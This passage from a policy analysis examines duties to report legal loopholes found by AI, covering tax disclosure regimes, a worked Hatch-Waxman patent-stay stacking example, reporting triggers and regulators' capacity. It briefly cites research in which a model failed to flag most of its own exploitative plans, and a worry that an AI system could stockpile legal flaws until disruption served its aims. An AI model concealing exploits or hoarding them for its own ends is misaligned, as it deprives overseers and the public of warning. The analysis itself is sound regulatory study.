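California may widen its law. Executive Order N-9-26 calls for state agencies to recommend changes that would cover incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. LawAI proposes that developers report any cyberattack a model carries out on its own, even if the attack does no damage, as well as anything they consider important for public safety, public health or national security. A gap in the rules on dangerous pathogens might fall under the second part, but an ordinary tax shelter would not. LawAI would also let the Office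 of Emergency Services add new kinds of incident by regulation. Whether the office could add loopholes would depend on how broadly legislators worded that power.

At the federal level, the proposed FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts had not become law by early December 2026.

### The remaining gap

The clearest gap in American tax law is that neither the taxpayer nor the AI service has to report a new plan if the service is cheap, the plan doesn't resemble any the IRS has named, and the losses stay below the reporting thresholds. In the UK, a small business that uses a chatbot to devise its own income tax scheme doesn't have to report it unless the chatbot's developer counts as a promoter. The EU's DAC6 directive does not cover schemes that stay within one country.

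If a thousand people get the same plan from the same model, each knows only about their own case. The developer may have all thousand conversations on its servers, but these laws do not clearly require it to look for the pattern or report it. The AI incident laws do not cover a lawful way around a banking, medicines or environmental rule unless using it contributes to one of the serious harms they list.

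## How a reporting duty for AI-found strategies could be written

In *Shelter Check*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2022) proposed a duty that would close part of this gap in US tax law. They asked the IRS or Congress to make taxpayers report any strategy that they or their advisers found with AI tools "not available to the general public". They feared that a large accounting or law firm would build a program to search all of tax law and use it quietly for its best-paying clients. Such a search takes a lot of computing power, because 100,000 legal texts form almost five billion pairs that might interact, and big firms can pay for that more easily than the IRS or academics can.

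A reporting duty for AI-found strategies would fit American law fairly well. The IRS already makes some deals reportable because of how advisers sell them, so it could make others reportable because somebody used AI to find them. The new category would include plans that courts uphold. In one case that Blair-Stanek and colleagues discuss, business owners had their tax-free retirement accounts own special export companies. An appeals court allowed the tax savings because Congress had expressly created both tax breaks.

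The proposal exempts public tools so that an adviser who researches a plan in Westlaw, a legal database, and models it in Excel would have nothing to report. That exemption now looks too wide. The common trust fund plan came from o1-preview, which any paying ChatGPT user could try, so the proposed category would not have covered it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues think this plan poses little danger because it would probably lose in court and is likely reportable anyway. But the next plan from a public model may hold up in court and not be reportable under other rules. Public and private tools have also become harder to separate, since a bank can run a public model inside its own search program. Bruce Schneier is "confident" that the major investment banks are already searching tax codes with AI in secret, but his post *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* on Schneier on Security offers no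 evidence.

Bloomberg Government's *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses*, a 2026 opinion article, calls for mandatory disclosure related to AI in tax preparation. It is about mistakes that cost businesses money, not loopholes. None of these proposals specifies who would report a loophole in drug or banking law, when, or to whom. A legislature would have to decide each of these points, and could draw several options for each from existing disclosure rules.

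### A test case from drug law

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 governs how generic copies of drugs reach the US market. When a company applies to sell a copy, the maker of the original can sue over a patent it has listed with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The lawsuit normally stops the FDA from approving the copy for up to 30 months, which gives a court time to decide the dispute. Before 2003, the maker could list another patent in the meantime, sue again and obtain another 30-month stay.

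Suppose a drug company under the old rules had told one of today's AI agents to maximise the revenue from a drug. The agent proposes listing two more patents, each shortly before the current stay runs out.

| Patent | Stay begins | Stay ends | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active ingredient | Month 0 | Month 30 | |
| Tablet coating | Month 24 | Month 54 | 24 months |
| Crystal form of the ingredient | Month 48 | Month 78 | 24 months |

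If the company earns an extra $20 million for every month without a generic competitor, the plan is worth $960 million, assuming no court rules sooner.

Congress closed this loophole in 2003 by allowing only one stay per generic application. Liu and colleagues report that in SocioHack, where a model looked for high scores under simulated rules, the first patch in the Hatch-Waxman case closed the same loophole. Later patches limited payments that keep generic makers off the market, a practice the Supreme Court had opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. The patches after that limited product hopping, in which a company moves patients to a slightly changed version of a drug before copies of the old one arrive. Congress had not passed such limits as of 2026, so a model that starts with old loopholes can move on to open ones.

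Every step in the stacking plan is ordinary and visible. The FDA publishes the patents that companies list, and lawsuits are public. But officials cannot see that a single plan connects the steps. Liu and colleagues regard this as a general problem with agents, because a plan may become harmful only when the model combines individually allowed actions.

### Who would file

The drug company, as the deployer, is the obvious choice to report the strategy. It knows which patents it expects to hold, when it means to list them and what a month of delay is worth. Tax law already makes companies report schemes they devise in-house. But the company would have to report itself, and it may choose not to.

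A firm that sells AI-driven search is more like a promoter. If a software company offered eight drugmakers a "patent calendar" that timed their listings, it could file one report explaining the method and naming all eight before any of them used it. The company could hardly claim not to know what its own product does. But when a drugmaker runs its own agent, there is no seller to file such a report.

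The model's developer can observe the most companies but knows the least about each case. It might notice that agents at five drugmakers had begun to suggest the same timing, which none of the five could know. It would rarely know whether the patents existed, whether anyone had listed them or who had gained. If people run a downloadable model on their own computers, its developer can't see any of this.

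The developer would have only partial knowledge, like the helpers covered by DAC6, which CMS's *Persons required to report* calls "service providers". According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *DAC 6 reporting for finance parties*, a bank that had studied documents on a deal's structure before lending might be unable to prove that it knew too little to report. An AI developer that stores conversations and scans them for misuse would have the same difficulty, and could reduce it by scanning less.

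One sensible arrangement would require the seller to report if there is one, and the deployer to report otherwise. The developer would report only patterns it noticed. Some duplication may be harmless. Noked and Marcone point out that once a company has worked out that a scheme is reportable, filing the report costs little more. A drugmaker could still avoid duplication by quoting the seller's reference number when it lists a patent, as UK taxpayers do on their returns.

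A reporting duty is harder to apply to foreign companies. Noked and Marcone suggest that participating governments require accounting firms with offices in many countries to report schemes handled by any of those offices, including those in countries that have not joined. A legislature could try the same with foreign AI companies that have a local subsidiary.

### Tax hallmarks without a seller

Many tax hallmarks describe a sale. They stop working when a company's own agent finds the plan at almost no cost.

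| Hallmark | With cheap search and no seller | In the drug case |
|---|---|---|
| Named scheme | Works once officials know the scheme | Catches the next drugmaker, not the first |
| Secrecy clause | Fails, because no adviser imposes one | No clause |
| Fee tied to the result | Fails | No fee |
| Standard documents | Fails if the agent tailors each plan | One tailored plan |
| Large loss | Works, but only for tax | No tax loss |
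| Contrived step | Works | A listing timed to the end of a stay |
| Main benefit test | Works as a filter | The delay may be worth more than the coating patent |

The UK's hypothetical tests last longer, but the fee test would fail before the secrecy test. A plan worth $960 million would meet the fee test today, because a promoter could charge a premium for it. Once any chatbot can produce the plan for the price of a subscription, nobody will pay a premium, so the test would stop covering the plan just as it became easy to copy. The secrecy test would still cover it, because a drugmaker would prefer the FDA not to know of its plan however little the plan cost.

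Noked and Marcone are sceptical of the main benefit test because cautious advisers may report schemes that do not meet it, while aggressive advisers may argue that their own schemes fall outside it. Officials might have better evidence when a company uses an AI agent, because the agent's records may show what the company told it to maximise and the forecast earnings from each step. If nearly all the coating patent's forecast value came from the delay, the company would struggle to argue that it had listed the patent mainly to protect the coating.

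### Triggers made for AI

The trigger closest to the 2022 proposal is an automated search over rules. A company would have to report a plan if a system had generated many candidate plans under a body of law and ranked them by payoff. This would cover a bank's secret search program, but it is less clear whether it would cover the drug company's agent, which has to read the FDA's rules to do its job. Even the untrained model in SocioHack found more than half of the historical loopholes when it was just asked for plans. If answering such a request counts as a search, nearly every agent in a regulated business performs one, but excluding it would let companies find many loopholes without triggering the duty.

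Repeated use across customers would show that a loophole is spreading, and a seller or developer could count the cases without making a legal judgment. But a threshold of ten customers would miss the drug plan, which is worth $960 million to a single company.

The size of the gain is easy to check, since companies forecast it before they act. But companies can split a plan to stay below a threshold, and some gains are hard to express in money, such as longer shifts for a haulage firm's drivers. A high threshold would also leave the existing gap in tax law open. The $800,000 loss from the trust fund plan saves $160,000 in tax at a rate of 20 percent, far below a threshold of, say, $10 million. If a thousand customers of one AI service used the plan, together they would save $160 million. The threshold should therefore apply to the total across a seller's customers as well as to each user.

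A conflict with a rule's stated purpose comes closest to the definition of a loophole, but people will disagree about the purpose. The 30-month stay, for example, gives courts time to settle patent disputes before a generic drug goes on sale. A drugmaker with three patents could argue that three stays serve that purpose. In the United States, forcing a company to give its opinion on whether a strategy conflicts with a rule's purpose would also invite a free speech challenge. The company couldn't safely leave that judgment to its AI agent either, because the model in SocioHack failed to flag most of its own loopholes.

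Drafters could instead use facts that tend to accompany such a conflict and leave the question of purpose to officials. For example, a company might have to report an AI system's plan above a certain value in either of two situations:

- The plan obtains a one-off or time-limited benefit more than once.
- One of its steps does little except move the company to the other side of a legal line, such as a date, a threshold or a definition.

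The stacked stays fit the first description, but an agent's reminder to sue over the company's main patent fits neither. A real drawback of the rule is that a company with three valuable inventions would also have to report, even if it did not intend any delay. For such cases, Noked and Marcone propose that a committee of experts keep an exemption list, much like Blank's angel list, and name new arrangements that companies must report. This would not help with the drivers' shifts, for which lawmakers would need a threshold based on safety instead of money.

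### Proving that AI took the decisive step

Schneier expects AI systems to propose many tricks, some of them useless, and lawyers and accountants to verify the good ones, justify them and market them to wealthy clients. By then a plan may look as if people devised it without AI. A company could also have an employee rewrite its AI agent's idea as a memo.

People may also contribute before the AI does. In the common trust fund plan, o1-preview recombined elements from the researchers' prompt. If the legal test were who supplied the elements, that plan would count as human-made. It makes more sense to ask who combined them, since a loophole of this kind exists only when the elements work together.

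A legal presumption could settle many disputes over whether an AI found a plan. If records show that an agent set out the combination before any person did, the plan would count as AI-found unless the company could produce an earlier human source. For example, if the drug company's agent described the three stays in month 6 and its patent lawyer wrote them up in month 8, the company would have to report the plan. A lawyer's memo describing the stays in month 5 would rebut the presumption.

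A reporting duty that covers only strategies found by AI would work only if companies had to keep their AI agents' records and faced a penalty for deleting them. Even then, a company with careful records would be easier to catch than one whose staff use chatbots on their own phones. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by applying the duty whether or not AI found the strategy, and asking about the AI system's role in the report itself. The duty would then be easier to enforce, but it would also cover the kinds of strategies that lawyers have devised without AI for decades.

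### Discovery, adoption or use

An agent may find loopholes long before anyone uses them, and most may never be used. In a 100-round run on the drug rules, SocioHack's model found 64 loopholes. If discovery alone triggered the duty to report, the company would have to report all 64 or pay someone to find out which worked.

Many US tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, according to Blair-Stanek and colleagues. At nine hours each, the least that any strategy in their dataset took, expert work on 64 plans would cost at least $576,000. Models are cheaper than experts, and OpenAI's o3 recognised 35 of the 36 genuine strategies as viable without an expert's analysis to guide it. But it also accepted a third of the broken ones, so an agent that mostly produced bad ideas would still generate mostly worthless reports.

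A duty to report that begins at discovery may also discourage companies from looking for loopholes. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), which draws on a workshop about flaws in AI systems, warns that organisations may prefer not to learn about their own vulnerabilities. A bank that uses AI to test its compliance with the rules might stop if it had to report every gap it found.

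However, there is a good argument for requiring disclosure as soon as a flaw is found. Sadler and Sherburn warn that an AI system could accumulate flaws in the law and hold them until disruption served its aims. A duty that began only with use would give no warning of these flaws. Lawmakers could limit a discovery duty to legal zero-days, which cause serious disruption without a court case and take weeks or months to repair. A flaw that suddenly voided a regulator's powers would probably qualify, but the stacked stays would not, because they depend on lawsuits.

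For everything else, starting the time limit at adoption is a reasonable compromise. DAC6's time limit can already start when an arrangement is ready to use, before anyone takes the first step. According to the tax advice website Tax Natives, the EU's top court ruled that advisers' duty to report starts when an arrangement moves from the conceptual to the operational stage. In the drug case, that might be when the head of patents approves the plan in month 8. The table is based on an assumed reporting deadline of one month after that approval.

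| Trigger | When it happens | Report due | Warning before the second stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Agent proposes the plan, month 6 | Month 7 | 17 months |
| Adoption | Manager approves it, month 8 | Month 9 | 15 months |
| Use | Company lists the coating patent, month 23 | Month 24 | None |

Requiring a report only when the company adopts a strategy gives regulators just two months less warning, and the company doesn't have to report the 63 plans it never pursued. If an AI agent can act without approval, its first step outside the company, such as filing a form, would have to count as adoption.

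### What the regulator would receive

A tax office could do little with a report about drug patents. The FDA administers the stays, the Federal Trade Commission enforces competition law, and only Congress can change the act. A deployer usually knows its regulator and could report to it. A developer that noticed the same strategy in several industries would need a central office that could pass the information to each regulator.

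Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* describes a proposal for a similar office, a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would track known flaws in AI systems and developers' efforts to fix them. It was proposed partly because a flaw in one model often appears in others. Different models may also find the same loophole, because they read the same laws. The proposed centre would be a public clearinghouse, but an office for loopholes would have to keep at least some reports confidential until lawmakers could act.

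In tax, legislators could add AI-found strategies to an existing reporting regime, but the EU may soon narrow its own, DAC6. The European Commission proposed changes to it on 24 June 2026, according to KPMG's *EC issues DAC recast proposal*. Arthur Cox's *The Recast Directive on Administrative Cooperation* explains that companies covered by the EU's 15 percent minimum tax would no longer have to report under DAC6, partly because the minimum rate should make aggressive planning pointless. That tax generally applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If the changes are adopted, an AI category within DAC6 would miss the companies best able to pay for private AI searches for tax strategies.

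Deadlines for reporting AI incidents are shorter than most deadlines for reporting tax schemes. PYMNTS reports that a US bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require AI companies to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents. A drugmaker planning its patents months ahead could have 30 days after adopting a strategy to report it, as long as it did so before taking the first step. If an AI agent had already acted by itself, a deadline of seven days after an employee found out would be more suitable.

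The report should stick to facts. The drug company's might contain the following:

- **Rule used:** the 30-month stay.
- **Steps:** list the coating patent in month 23 and sue in month 24, then do the same with the crystal patent in months 47 and 48.
- **Expected effect:** no generic approval before month 78, instead of month 30.
- **Expected gain:** $960 million.
- **Origin:** the agent and model used, the instruction to maximise revenue, and the agent's proposal from month 6.
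- **Status:** approved in month 8, with no steps taken yet.

The FDA would learn of the coating patent from its own patent list in month 23 and would have to guess the motive. With this report, it would learn in month 9 about a stay due to begin in month 48. It could not refuse a stay that the law granted, but it would have more than three years to ask Congress to act before the last stay began. A report from the developer would also show that agents at other drugmakers were suggesting the same plan, though the developer probably could not say which drugmakers had adopted it.

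### Safe harbours and penalties

As in tax, a company's report of a plan should not count as an admission of wrongdoing or as approval of the plan. People who look for loopholes to warn the government need more protection. The Stanford framework proposes legal and technical safe harbours so that AI companies cannot sue good-faith testers or ban their accounts. A similar rule could protect an academic who asks a model to find gaps in the Hatch-Waxman Act and sends the results to the FDA.

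Developers need a different safe harbour, because they will scan conversations less if doing so exposes them to penalties for every loophole they overlook. The law could instead excuse honest misses by any developer that made reasonable checks and reported what it found. Clear definitions matter here as well. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also calls for stronger incentives to report AI incidents voluntarily.

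Penalties tied to an adviser's fee would do little to deter a service that charges $500 for a plan worth millions. Fixed penalties also do little to deter large companies. The US penalty for a corporation that fails to report a listed transaction is at most $200,000, or about 0.02 percent of what the drug company stood to gain. A penalty set as a percentage of the user's gain would deter more, but officials would have to estimate that gain.

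Another option is to withhold the benefit. If the drug company had hidden its plan, the law could deny it the automatic stay for the coating patent, an extra delay worth $480 million. The company could still sue for infringement, but the FDA would not have to wait for the outcome.

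## Whether regulators could use the reports

A regulator that received reports of AI-found strategies would have to identify the real loopholes, keep them secret, and get the rules changed before many people copied them. The IRS struggled with unnecessary reports even when people wrote them without AI, and AI agents could produce many more.

### How many reports would be worth reading

Suppose companies' agents produce 100,000 plans in a year, and an AI filter decides which of them the companies report. Assume that 1 percent of the plans exploit a loophole, and that the filter catches 37 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The 37 percent figure is the share of its own loopholes that the model in SocioHack flagged as exploitative.

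| | Plans | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a loophole | 1,000 | 370 | 630 |
| Harmless | 99,000 | 4,950 | 94,050 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,320 | 94,680 |

Only 370 of the 5,320 reports, about 7 percent, describe a loophole. The filter clears 95 percent of the harmless plans, but there are 99 of those for every loophole, so its few mistakes still swamp the real finds. In general:

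useful share = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of plans that exploit a loophole, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless plans that it wrongly flags. Only c comes from an experiment, and Liu and colleagues found that it varied greatly between subjects. The next table uses different assumptions.

| Assumptions | True reports | False reports | Useful share |
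|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 370 | 4,950 | 7% |
| Filter catches 90% of loopholes | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Filter wrongly flags 1% | 370 | 990 | 27% |
| Both improvements | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 10% of plans exploit a loophole | 3,700 | 4,500 | 45% |
| 0.1% of plans exploit a loophole | 37 | 4,995 | 0.7% |

The reports may be worth reading even if only 7 percent of them are useful. Officials would read about 14 reports for each one that described a loophole. At nine hours per report, the least time the Shelter Check expert needed to reconstruct a strategy, finding one loophole would take roughly 130 hours. Even at a private tax lawyer's rate of $1,000 an hour, that would cost $130,000, which is very small compared with the $960 million drug patent plan. But it would be a poor bargain if the loophole saved one person $198,000 and nobody else copied it.

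The total number of reports matters more than the share. Reading all 5,320 reports at nine hours each would occupy about 28 full-time officials, which a national tax authority could manage. If agents produced ten million plans instead, the authority would need about 2,800 officials.

A regulator could run its own AI filter on the incoming reports. If this second filter kept 90 percent of the true reports and 10 percent of the false ones, officials would have 333 true and 495 false reports left, and 40 percent would be useful. But that assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If they were similar models and the second one kept half of the false reports, the useful share would be only 12 percent. In either case, a second filter would not recover the 630 loopholes that the companies never reported.

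AI may be more reliable at sorting reports than at judging them. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) used a language model to summarise the public's suggestions for what the IRS should work on, and identified five main themes. A regulator could similarly group reports that describe the same plan and start with the groups that have the largest stated gains.

### What the IRS can handle now

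The IRS has already received large numbers of public comments, some of them written with AI. In August 2023, it proposed a regulation on digital asset transactions, such as sales of cryptocurrency, which drew 44,821 comments. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) reports that some commenters said they had used AI, while others complained that somebody was "spamming" the agency with AI-written submissions. A proposal on clean hydrogen drew almost 30,000 comments later that year, but officials attributed that volume to templates handed out by interest groups.

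The IRS has software that finds identical and nearly identical comments, such as those copied from templates, but has used it for only about five regulations. AI can word the same point differently for each person, which makes duplicates harder to spot. In January 2026, officials told GAO that they had no way to identify comments written with AI.

Still, IRS officials said that they had enough staff at the time and that the flood of comments had not substantially changed their timetable. US law requires them to consider every distinct comment, but a disclosure law could let them leave low-ranked reports unread.

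The IRS has since lost many employees. *IRS took twice as long to process paper returns* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency needed a month to process paper tax returns in 2026, double the time of the year before, partly because of staff shortages. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would make up for some of the lost staff. But FedScoop reports that several IRS units cut the people who supported their AI work.

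GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. About 61 percent were still in development, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*. GAO found that the agency's January 2026 inventory listed no system for analysing comments on regulations. A system for judging loopholes would be harder to build, because someone would have to know which of its answers were wrong.

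### Software flaws: finding outruns fixing

Software security is an example of AI finding flaws faster than people can deal with them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models so they can look for security flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, the often unpaid developers who look after each project.

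Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the security flaws it finds. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. After seven months, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers.

The ledger makes the record look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that Anthropic's own dashboard counts 629 flaws as patched, because it includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The dashboard, published by Anthropic (2026), gives these totals for 2 November:

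| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found by AI models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

On the more generous count, maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Some of the rest were recent, and patches take time, but the backlog is growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that the models added 11,813 findings between early September and early November, while the ledger gained 15 fixes. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's wider count of fixes rose by about 208 from the 421 quoted in September in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

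The first bottleneck is checking the reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It now sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which leaves the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, went through 34 such reports. Nineteen did not describe vulnerabilities, six described minor ones, and nine had yet to be assessed.

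The outside firms had confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed. This is consistent with Stenberg's experience, because they reviewed a different set of findings and counted a real bug as valid even if the maintainer would see no reason to fix it. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical severity, while the maintainers called 51.3 percent that severe. A company might similarly overstate what a loophole is worth, or understate it if a large number would attract attention.

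Checking each finding first seems to help. KIberblick runs a much smaller AI search and verifies every flaw before a maintainer sees it. It says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. The figure is self-reported and comes from one small project, but it suggests that a loophole law should require companies to have an expert check each plan before filing it. The companies would pay for the checking and need more time than the five working days that UK promoters get.

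Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy is also to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle. A company with a legal deadline couldn't slow down in this way, so a loophole law would have to control the number of reports through its thresholds.

### Reporting duties for software flaws

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their digital products that attackers are already exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines:

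1. Within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting the flaw, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends general information and a first assessment.
3. Within 14 days of a fix becoming available, it sends a final report.

The reports go to ENISA and to a national response team, which passes them to the teams in other countries where the product is on sale. In exceptional circumstances, the national team can delay passing them on.

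A flaw that nobody has exploited does not trigger the duty. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the legal test, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. This keeps the number of reports down but gives no early warning, and a loophole duty that began only with use would have the same drawback. The EU duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to judge its effects.

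China requires companies to report earlier. Since September 2021, they have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, even if nobody has exploited them. In 2022, Microsoft said that hackers based in China were using more previously unknown flaws, and that the rule was probably part of the reason. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not prove that the hackers got the flaws from the ministry. A tax authority has little reason to exploit a loophole in its own law, but it might be slow to warn a foreign government about a loophole that saves companies from its own country money abroad.

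Both rules rely on manufacturers, who can repair their own products and usually want to. A company that finds a loophole cannot change the law, and it profits from the loophole until the law changes. It therefore has much more reason to stay silent than a software company does.

*AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (Simon, Silverstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a US presidential order of June 2026 that calls for a public-private clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for software flaws, checking them and distributing patches. A similar office for regulation could coordinate the scanning and checking, but only a legislature or regulator could change the rules to close the loopholes.

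### Storing and publishing loopholes

A database of open loopholes would be worth stealing. In 2017, hackers published a tool that the US National Security Agency had built around a flaw in Windows. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable computers in hospitals and companies around the world. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many organisations had not installed it.

People with authorised access can be just as dangerous. In Australia, a partner at the accounting firm PwC helped the government design a law against tax avoidance by multinationals, and shared confidential plans with colleagues. The firm then used them to win business from companies the law would affect. Officials who review loophole reports would also have skills that advisory firms pay well for, and many would eventually want to work for one.

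The regulator can limit the damage by giving each official access to only a few reports and deleting details once lawmakers have closed the gap. Anthropic's ledger suggests another method. Before Anthropic reveals a flaw, it publishes only a hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is unchanged.

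A company could register a hash of the loophole's description on the day its agent found it, and file the full description only when it adopted a plan that used the loophole. The hash would prove when the company knew about the loophole without adding to the secrets held on file. But the regulator couldn't act on a hash, so this would suit the many loopholes that companies find and never use.

The government eventually has to warn the public, and a warning can teach the method. The IRS doesn't publish how it selects returns for audit for much the same reason. A vague warning is fairly safe if readers have no AI help, because most of them couldn't reconstruct the scheme. But someone with a language model could paste in the warning and the relevant law and ask for the missing steps. This is plausible, since the common trust fund plan came from a prompt based on a known strategy.

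Software companies handle this problem with a deadline. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days to deal with serious flaws before it publishes the details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Thirty days would be too short to fix most laws. In a sample of ten proposed tax regulations, GAO found that the public had a median of 61.5 days just to comment.

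Proposing a rule against a scheme also tells anyone who reads the draft that the scheme may still work. US tax law generally lets a final regulation apply from the date of the proposal, which removes most of the benefit of copying the scheme in the meantime. Regulators in other fields often cannot backdate their rules, so their proposals would publicize a loophole that people could use until the final rule took effect.

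### Why laws are slower to repair than code

A software maintainer can usually test a suspected flaw and its fix by attacking a copy of the program. Officials can't test a tax plan this way, so they have to predict how judges would read the law, and they often learn about a new rule's side effects only after people have started to follow it.

The maintainers of a program can also release a fix without asking its users. A US agency usually has to take public comments, as *Mann Construction* showed. It must also respond to them in the final rule and publish that rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. One part of the digital asset regulation wasn't finished until July 2024, and the other wasn't finished until December 2024. Congress and the president then cancelled the second part in the spring of 2025. That rule was about reporting transactions, but a rule that closes a loophole would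 go through the same steps. The IRS can issue temporary regulations immediately, but it must propose a permanent version at the same time, and the temporary one expires after three years.

People who profit from a loophole will fight efforts to close it, whereas few users defend a security flaw. They also have an advantage in court. A taxpayer whose bill rises because of a new regulation can generally sue, but other taxpayers usually can't sue the IRS for leaving a loophole open. One expert told GAO that this imbalance might lead the agency to write rules that bring in less revenue.

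Lawmakers do have one advantage over programmers, which is that a change in the law applies to everyone from the same day, while a software patch protects only the people who install it. The Barclays buyback showed that the British government can act within weeks of a report when ministers control a majority in Parliament and care about the money.

The Treasury couldn't issue a separate regulation for each of hundreds of loopholes a year. It and the IRS issued 231 final tax regulations between January 2017 and March 2026, or about 25 a year, and many of those implemented new laws. If each of the 370 true reports in the first example needed its own regulation, issuing them all at that rate would take almost 15 years. In practice, many reports would describe the same loophole, one regulation can close several loopholes, and officials might decide to leave the harmless ones open.

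AI could speed up the drafting of new rules, but a quick fix may not last. In SocioHack, old exploits often still worked because the AI-written patches blocked the visible symptom but not the underlying mechanism. A broader rule might last longer, but someone would need time to check whether it also restricts ordinary business.

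## Arguments for and against a special duty, and the alternatives

Suppose two neighbours each save $160,000 in tax with the common trust fund plan, one on a lawyer's advice and the other on a chatbot's. The government loses the same amount in both cases, but under a special duty for AI-found strategies, only the second neighbour would have to report the plan.

### Whether origin should matter

Opponents of such a duty can point to two 1935 rulings that recognised a right to reduce one's taxes by lawful means. The Duke of Westminster paid his gardener partly through a formal deed promising a yearly sum, because he could deduct such payments but not wages. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, allowed the deduction and held that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. In *Gregory v. Helvering*, the US Supreme Court said that this right "cannot be doubted".

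Evelyn Gregory lost her tax case even though her steps fitted the wording of the rules on corporate reorganisations. Her company owned shares that she wanted to sell without first paying tax on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it six days after founding it. The court held that this was not the kind of reorganisation Congress had meant.

Neither judgment gave taxpayers a right to keep their planning secret, and the EU's top court has since accepted a duty to report lawful arrangements. The right to avoid tax is therefore a weak objection to reporting in general, but a better one to singling out one group that uses the right in the same way as everyone else.

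Supporters can reply that the law already takes into account how a plan came about, since secrecy clauses and refundable fees can make a plan reportable. The use of AI to find a plan could be a similar warning sign, but only while it helps officials tell plans that exploit loopholes from harmless ones. The table assumes that 100 of 2,000 large tax plans exploit a loophole, and that AI use is at first much more common among those 100 than among the rest.

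| | All plans | AI-found today | AI-found once nearly everyone uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a loophole | 100 | 60 | 95 |
| Harmless | 1,900 | 190 | 1,805 |
| Total | 2,000 | 250 | 1,900 |
| Share that exploit a loophole | 5% | 24% | 5% |

In the first case, officials who read only the AI-found plans find loopholes almost five times as often as they would by picking plans at random. In the second, they find loopholes no more often than they would at random.

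Companies could also credit the idea to an employee. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which catalogues ways around the EU's AI Act, cites earlier work on how companies can use a "human-in-the-loop" to exploit legal definitions of software.

The best arguments for a special duty are about what AI changes in practice: scale, simultaneous use and speed. *LegalSim* (2025), a simulation of legal disputes between AI agents, describes how agents can use gaps in procedure to impose cost and delay. The main risk it identifies is that small gains add up until exploits dominate the whole system. A popular model can also give the same plan to thousands of people in a week, while a law firm passes a new idea to one client at a time. The legal zero-days that Sadler and Sherburn describe cause disruption immediately.

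The last argument for a special duty is that when AI finds a loophole, there may be nobody involved who has professional duties. Britain's main professional tax bodies forbid their members to promote tax planning that sets out to defeat the clear intention of Parliament. Members who break this rule risk discipline, but a chatbot doesn't. This difference is smaller than it looks, because many of the promoters still selling tax avoidance schemes in Britain don't follow professional standards either.

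Lawmakers could test for most of these differences directly. They could require a report when many people use the same plan, or when no qualified adviser has approved a large one. Either rule would cover a dangerous plan that a person devised and exempt a harmless one from a chatbot.

### A rule that ignores origin

The simplest neutral rule would require a report on any strategy above a certain size, whether a person or an AI found it. The table compares this rule, with a threshold of $10 million in expected gain, to a duty to report all strategies found by AI and no others. The pension example is invented.

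| Case | Expected gain | AI-only duty | Neutral rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays debt buyback | About £300 million | No report | Report |
| Drug patent plan found by an agent | $960 million | Report | Report |
| The same plan found by a patent lawyer | $960 million | No report | Report |
| Trust fund plan from a chatbot, one user | $160,000 | Report | No report |
| The same plan, 1,000 users | $160 million in total | Report | Report only if someone adds up the gains |
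| Large employer's ordinary pension contributions | $50 million | No report | Report, unless exempt |

The neutral rule works better for large cases and makes it pointless to argue about who had the idea. It works less well for small plans that spread widely, where AI may make the most difference.

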